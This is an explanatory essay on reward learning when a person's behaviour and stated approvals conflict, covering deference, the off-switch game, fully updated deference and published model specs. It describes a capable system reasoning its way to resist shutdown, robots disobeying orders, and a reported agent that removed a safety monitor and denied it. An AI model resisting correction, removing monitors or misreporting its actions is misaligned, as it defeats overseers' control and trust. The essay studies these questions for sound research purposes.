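Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, learned a separate reward function from each of six kinds of simulated feedback and then averaged them. The average did as well as the best single kind of feedback in one simulated task, controlling a running robot, but no better than a typical kind in another. Giving more weight to the reward functions whose predictions seemed more certain didn't reliably fix this.

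In Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, the learner instead fits one reward function to demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals together. On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is close to the best possible, this scored 100 and 95 in two grid tasks where averaging scored 55 and 47. But more evidence wasn't always better. In a moon-landing task, all four kinds together scored about 94, while demonstrations alone scored 116. (Scores above 100 are possible because the benchmark policy isn't perfect.)

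Baur and colleagues also tested a learner that was wrong about one kind of feedback. For demonstrations and comparisons, they made the simulated person noisier than the learner assumed, which is equivalent to setting β too high. With faulty comparisons, ratings or stop signals, the learner kept at least 90% of its performance. With faulty demonstrations it kept only 38 to 50%, roughly the same as when all four kinds were faulty at once. The learner had only one demonstration in these grid tasks, against 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals, so trusting a single demonstration too much could undo most of what it had learned from the other feedback.

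Baur and colleagues' method needs no explicit weights, and they present it as an advantage that nobody has to decide how much each kind of feedback should count. But β and similar settings for the other kinds of feedback now have the same effect as those weights. A designer can have the method estimate these settings too, on assumptions about how people plausibly behave.

None of this later work tests a conflict like Alice's. All three papers used feedback from simulated people with one true reward function, and the errors in that feedback were mostly random. LEOPARD and MAVRL still assume that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward function is fixed, which is false when the same self-image influences every answer. MAVRL could often recover from one faulty source because it had three good ones, but Alice's robot has only two sources, so it can't tell which is faulty. These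 methods are better than MIRD at learning complicated reward functions from a lot of feedback, but unlike MIRD, they weren't designed for sources that contradict each other.

### Past choices against written instructions

In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment with real people, past choices guided an AI slightly better than written instructions did. Both sources look less impressive compared with how well the AI could do with no information about the person.

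| What the AI had to go on | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy past choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's past choices | 73% |
| All 13 past choices | 74% |

Instructions therefore added 6 percentage points and past choices added 9. AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices themselves, so the weakness seems to lie in how people write instructions rather than in the use of words. People's own instructions were also much shorter than the AI's, averaging 239 characters against 1,546.

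The averages hide large differences between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Instructions did worst for people whose choices departed most from standard economic theory, perhaps because their preferences were harder to describe.

A designer can't rely on just asking people which source to use, because participants were bad at judging this. Each had to pick one of the two AIs to choose for them, and where one was better, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly different from guessing. Most picked the AI they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were wrong, and they greatly overestimated the gap between the two.

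Ellis and Huang also gave two AI models both sources and looked at what each model did when the sources pointed to different lotteries. The sources disagreed in 25% of cases with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When they did, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training puts more emphasis on what users say they want, but they didn't test this. An AI model that gets both kinds of evidence will weigh them somehow even if its designer never decides how, and the weights can change when the designer switches to another model.

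The published figures also allow a rough estimate of which source was right in these conflicts. Each question had only two options, so whenever the two AIs disagreed, exactly one of them was right. If x is the share of conflicts in which the past choices were right, the gap of 3 points between the two AIs must come from the 25% of cases where they disagreed:

0.25 × (x − (1 − x)) = 0.03, so x = 0.56.

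Past choices were right in about 56% of conflicts and instructions in about 44%, which would justify only a slight preference for past choices. Following instructions 67% of the time, regardless of which source was right, would have made Claude right in about 48% of conflicts.

Even the small edge needs qualifying, because scoring both AIs on people's later choices favors the one that saw their past choices. Ellis and Huang recognize this problem, noting that people's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or a wish to look good makes them say one thing and do another. Both probably affect choices between lotteries less than choices about cake.

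The experiment also didn't collect endorsements. To find out how much weight endorsements deserve, a new experiment would have to give one AI people's past choices and give another AI their reactions to choices an AI had made for them. It could then show people where the two AIs disagreed, and score both AIs against what the people decided after thinking it over.

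## Decide how far a capable system should defer

After carefully combining Alice's meals with her answers, the robot was 54% confident that she prefers cake. The designer still has to decide whether the robot may act on that estimate when Alice tells it something different. Deference means following a person's instruction or correction even when it conflicts with the learner's own estimate. The robot has to defer sometimes or it will persist in its own mistakes, but if it always defers, it will repeat Alice's.

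### Why capability raises the stakes

Suppose a car infers from its owner's driving that every minute saved on the commute is worth 1 point. The inference misses the discomfort of riding in a fast car, which subtracts t²/10 points when the car saves t minutes. A car that can save only 3 minutes gives its owner 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 points, so the error is hard to notice. A more capable car that can save 15 minutes gives 15 − 22.5 = −7.5. Both cars have the same wrong reward function, but the second does more harm because it is better at maximizing that function. An owner who liked the first car would have had no warning about the second.

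The designer could avoid this by having the car copy the owner's driving instead of optimizing anything. A car that copies stays close to what the owner has done, so it is less likely to do something extreme. But it will drive only about as well as the owner. It may smooth out random slips, but it will keep habits such as braking late. Endorsements don't impose the same limit, because people can recognize better driving than they can produce. But the first problem returns if the car optimizes a reward function inferred from what people approved.

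### When disobedience pays

Obeying orders limits a robot in a similar way to copying. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a person who supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows the true reward function, which is a weighted sum of features of each action. The person's orders follow the β formula, so they are usually good and sometimes mistaken. The robot learns about the weights from the orders. (The paper's β is the inverse of reliability.)

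The paper proves that a robot with a correct model does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. In each round the robot calculates the expected reward of every available action from everything it has seen, including the latest order, and takes the best one. Obeying is one of those actions, so its choice can't have a lower expected reward than obeying. The two robots behave identically only if the person never gives a bad order.

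If its estimate of the weights converges on the truth, the robot eventually obeys only the orders that are best for the person. In the long run, it gains more from a person who makes more mistakes, because there is more to correct. But it takes longer to get the weights right, because that person's orders are poorer evidence of them.

The proof is simple, but a robot that acts on it may disobey a sensible order. With β = 1, nine orders of cake out of ten put the odds that Alice prefers cake at about 3,000 to 1, as before. She now orders toast, which lowers the odds to about 1,100 to 1, so the robot still brings her cake. If the model is right, this is a good decision, because someone with β = 1 orders the wrong food 27% of the time. But the model also assumes that what she wants is fixed. If her doctor warned her about sugar that morning, the robot has overruled an order she had good reason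 to give.

### Features the robot doesn't know about

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the robot's list of features is wrong. They simulated a person choosing among ten actions and drew the features and the true weights at random.

A robot whose list of features left out some that the person cared about obeyed less often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose list included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than one with the correct list. It still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and over time this advantage grew to the largest possible.

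A version of one of their examples shows why missing features make a robot disobedient. Suppose the robot assumes that Alice's enjoyment of cake rises or falls steadily with the size of the slice. She should then want the largest or smallest slice. If she orders a medium slice, no weight on size makes that her best choice, so the robot will never serve it, however often she asks. A robot with another feature, such as how full she feels afterward, could find weights that make a medium slice her best choice. Extra features give the robot more ways to interpret an order as reasonable before it concludes that the person made a mistake.

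This also gives the robot a way to detect missing features. It obeys every order for an initial period (ten rounds in the experiment) and checks whether it would have obeyed each order if that order were its only evidence. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass this check, because some set of weights will usually explain a single order. If the robot often fails it, the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

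The check relies on the robot using the weights that best fit the orders, with no prior expectation about what people tend to want. Such a robot is at least as likely to obey the first order as any other robot that acts on inferred weights. It also makes the same choices if the designer gets β wrong, because doubling the assumed noise doubles all the estimated weights. A robot that combines the orders with prior expectations does best if its model is correct, but it lacks this protection against a wrong β. Even the first robot would lose that protection in Alice's conflict, because changing β for one signal and not the other changes which food the robot favors.

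Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but that for now robots should err on the side of obedience. The simulations support this only weakly, because the simulated people made only random mistakes, but the argument is stronger. The case for disobedience depends on a correct model of the person, and a system can become much more capable without its model of Alice becoming more complete. Temptation and self-image make this problem worse, because the errors they cause aren't random.

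Obedience still needs exceptions. In the paper's example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

### The off-switch game

A correction matters most when the person wants the system to stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it isn't sure what U is. It can take the action without permission, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

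Suppose Alice's robot is about to bake a cake, which is worth 1 to her if she wants cake and −1 if she doesn't. If the robot is 54% confident that she wants cake, going ahead is worth 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.54 if she always judges correctly, because she lets the robot continue when that is good for her and stops it otherwise. An uncertain robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, even without a separate instruction.

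The result is less comfortable when people make mistakes. If the robot is right with probability p and Alice judges correctly with probability q, then in this example

going ahead = 2p − 1

waiting = pq − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − 1.

The robot should defer only while Alice's reliability, q, is greater than its own confidence, p. If q = 0.7, a robot that is 54% confident should wait, because the expected payoff is 0.24 for waiting and 0.08 for going ahead. A robot that is 95% confident should go ahead, because the payoffs are then 0.65 for waiting and 0.90 for going ahead.

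Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

incentive to wait = σ²·S − |μ|·C.

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. The first term can offset that loss if the robot is uncertain and the person tends to choose what is good for them. If the robot is certain what the person wants, σ is zero, and the robot has a reason to wait for the person's decision only if the person never errs.

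A capable system sometimes shouldn't defer. In the paper's example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But the same reasoning would let a car overrule an adult it had wrongly judged unreliable.

A designer can't solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified was easier to correct but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. But an overconfident robot is hard to correct. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes the same problem for a robot that knows the person is irrational.

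### No reason left to defer

If a robot defers only because it is uncertain, it loses its reason to defer as it learns. This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, to research by Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, including the off-switch game.

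The argument starts from a system that lets people switch it off because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. The system could do better still by watching people until it has learned all it can from their behavior. After that, an attempt to switch it off gives it no new information about what they want, so it will expect to do better by carrying on and has no reason left to let them stop it. A system that foresees this may also resist before it has finished learning, so that it survives to act on what it learns.

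This might be harmless if the system's model of people is correct, since it would have learned what they actually want. The objection applies to a system whose model is wrong. That system can learn everything available and still become confident in the wrong goal, and it will use the same wrong model to interpret people's attempts to correct it. In a small-scale example, a poor choice of β could leave Alice's robot 95% confident in the wrong food. In the calculation above, it would then overrule a person who is right 70% of the time.

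An obvious fix, making the system believe that it can't learn more by watching people, would also give it less reason to let their decisions guide it, because it must then believe that what people do reveals little about the goal. If no evidence can reduce its remaining uncertainty, it will act on the average of the possible goals, much as if it had a fixed goal.

The off-switch paper anticipates part of this. Its robot can learn about U only from the person's decision about the switch, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a robot with other sources of information might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. They also point out that even a robot that knew exactly what the person valued could be missing a fact about the world. A car that knew its owner wanted a quick, comfortable trip should still stop if the owner has seen a child run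 into the road. That is a good reason to keep listening, but it too weakens as the system becomes better than the person at observing the world.

The off-switch game supports deference while a system is uncertain about what people want, but it doesn't show that deference will last as the system learns. To keep a capable system correctable, a designer needs to give it a reason to accept correction even when it calculates that the person is wrong, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

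### What deferring means when the signals disagree

Both papers model the person as giving a single, consistent signal of what she wants. But Alice eats cake and approves of toast, so a robot could serve either one and describe that as deferring to her.

#### Following her reflective preference

The robot could serve what it predicts Alice would want after thinking it over. The usual objection is that this is paternalistic, since it overrides her choice for her own good. She hasn't done the thinking, and the robot's prediction might be wrong. If she insisted on cake, the robot could treat her insistence as more evidence of temptation, and then nothing she said could change its prediction. She might also care about deciding for herself, in which case the robot would take that from her even when it picked the right food.

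A defender of this option can reply that Alice's reflective preference is still her own, so a robot that serves toast because she would want it isn't imposing anyone else's view of how she should live. This reply is fair only if the evidence of what she would want comes from Alice and not from the designer's opinion about what she should eat.

#### Following her behavior

Serving Alice cake because she usually eats it can exploit her weaknesses, even if it seems more respectful. The party host does the same by refilling the bowl of chips, and this is worse when the host makes money from each bowl. A capable system could also learn when Alice is most likely to give in and offer her cake then, even though each choice she made would be voluntary.

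The paternalism objection is strongest when the robot restricts what Alice can do, for example by locking the tin. It is weaker when the robot is only deciding what to make unprompted, because the robot has to make something, and cake on the counter influences her as much as toast does. So the robot can reasonably give her reflective preference more weight when choosing what to offer than when deciding whether to let her have what she asks for.

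#### Following her current, informed instruction

A third proposal is that an instruction Alice gives now, knowing the relevant facts, outranks both her demonstrations and her endorsements. The robot does what she asks and uses its estimate of her values only when she hasn't asked for anything. This keeps the decision with her and lets her correct the robot's mistakes.

The requirement that Alice be informed is important. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, Mill thinks a bystander may pull the person back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. Similarly, the robot should tell Alice if the cake contains something she is allergic to, but once she knows what she is choosing, it shouldn't keep looking for reasons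 to refuse.

Alice can still give in to temptation under the proposal. Her "Cake, please" at four in the afternoon is current and informed, but it may come from the same impulse as reaching into the tin. She could also have said at breakfast, "Don't give me cake this afternoon, even if I ask." Under the rule, the robot follows the later instruction, which is what she was trying to prevent. The robot could respect both instructions by letting her set the terms in advance, as people did with the phone limits that took effect the next day. If she says at breakfast that she wants a half-hour wait before any cake, the robot can enforce the wait and then serve her.

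Deferring to instructions also doesn't cover most of what a system does. A passenger doesn't tell the car how far to stay behind the one ahead at every moment, and if they had to, there would be little point in having the car drive. The learner still needs to estimate what the passenger wants between instructions.

It helps to separate what the robot does from what it concludes about a person's preferences. If Alice orders toast, the robot can serve it without becoming confident that she prefers it. The robot in Milli and colleagues' model instead treats her order as evidence, then does whatever it estimates she would value most. A designer who has the robot follow orders gives up some of the gains from disobedience, but Alice can then change the robot's behavior even if its model of her is wrong.

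### Ask or act

Suppose Alice isn't giving instructions, and the robot has to decide whether to act on its 54% estimate or interrupt her to ask what she wants. If the robot gets it right, that is worth 1 to her, but answering a question subtracts 0.5 for her time and annoyance. Her answer matches what she wants 90% of the time, and the robot follows it.

If the robot is buying a month of food that it can't return, an error might cost 3. Then

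act: 0.54 × 1 − 0.46 × 3 = −0.84

ask: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.1.

If it is making one snack that Alice can swap for another, an error might cost only 0.1. Then

act: 0.54 × 1 − 0.46 × 0.1 ≈ 0.49

ask: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.39.

The robot should ask about the month of food but make the snack without asking. Asking becomes the better choice once the loss from an error exceeds about 0.39. A better estimate wouldn't change the decision about the snack, because even choosing by coin flip would be worth 0.45, more than asking. For the month of food, the robot would need to be at least 77.5% confident before it should act without asking.

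Doing nothing is often an option, and here it is worth 0. Asking about the month of food is worth only 0.1, assuming Alice's answers are right 90% of the time. If they were right 80% of the time, asking would be worth −0.3 and the robot should leave the shopping to her. The accuracy of her answers matters because her reply might come from the same self-image as her earlier approvals, so the robot should show her the conflict rather than ask again whether she likes toast.

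Asking becomes more attractive if one answer settles several decisions. If Alice's reply also covers tomorrow's snack, the penalty for asking falls to 0.25 per snack. Asking is then worth 0.64 per snack, compared with 0.49 for acting, so the robot should ask even though errors do little harm.

A question has no value if no answer would change what the robot does. If the robot had been 95% confident that cake was the right choice, a reply of "toast" would have lowered its confidence to 68%, and it would still have served cake. A designer can test whether any answer would change what a system does. If none would, either the question is pointless or the system is overconfident, and the designer should check for overconfidence before removing the question.

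### What developers tell their models

People already ask language models to act on their behalf, so AI developers have to set rules for cases like these. The largest developers have published documents describing how their models should behave.

#### OpenAI

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how its GPT models should behave, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first. OpenAI says models should serve what people value, and that instructions are usually the clearest signal of it. It argues that more capable models also need to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions don't cover every situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications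 within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

In the new Model Spec passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI says it doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval". But it also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. GPT should consider how a user might respond to new information or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email they may regret, GPT can raise the concern and help them reflect. It shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made.

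That is close to always following a current, informed instruction. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from a German technology site, reports a more specific rule, that preferences a model infers from context never override explicit instructions from the same or a higher level of authority. A model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't turn a single request into a lasting preference. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, it should state its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an automatic bill-paying agent checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. The arithmetic for Alice's shopping supports the same policy, because a payment to the wrong account may be hard to recover.

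The rule doesn't settle a conflict between demonstrations and endorsements, because it ranks instructions above inferences and both signals lead to inferences. If a user accepts long answers every day but gives a thumbs-up to short ones, and has never asked for either, the model still has to decide which signal to believe. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes many of the new examples because several considerations already support their answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. The bill with changed bank details is one such example, since few people would object to checking it.

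OpenAI also requires GPT to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. This partly answers the problem of fully updated deference, because the requirement still applies when the model becomes sure of what people want. But a model can be required to defer without being disposed to. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

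#### Anthropic

In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks whether a person would endorse their reliance on Claude on reflection. Someone who wants a working program may be happy never to learn how to write one, but a student who asks for the same program may be undermining their reason for enrolling. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the rules and principles in OpenAI's document.

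The reflective standard is a better target than continued use, which a model could increase by making people dependent. But in the middle of a conversation, Claude usually has to judge what the person would endorse, often from mixed evidence. The student may ask for finished programs every evening but say every weekend that they want to learn. Ratings can't settle the question, since Anthropic's researchers found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. And if the student says they have thought about it and just want the program, the reflective standard may still conflict with their right to decide.

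A driver could create the same difficulty by correcting the car with an action. Suppose they ask the car on Monday to use its cautious style from now on, then press the accelerator on Tuesday to close a gap. The request is an explicit instruction, but the pedal press is both a demonstration and a correction, and it is more recent. Under the approach that separates acting from learning, the car should speed up at once if it is safe, then return to the cautious style for the next trip. If the driver keeps pressing the pedal, the car should ask about it once they have parked.
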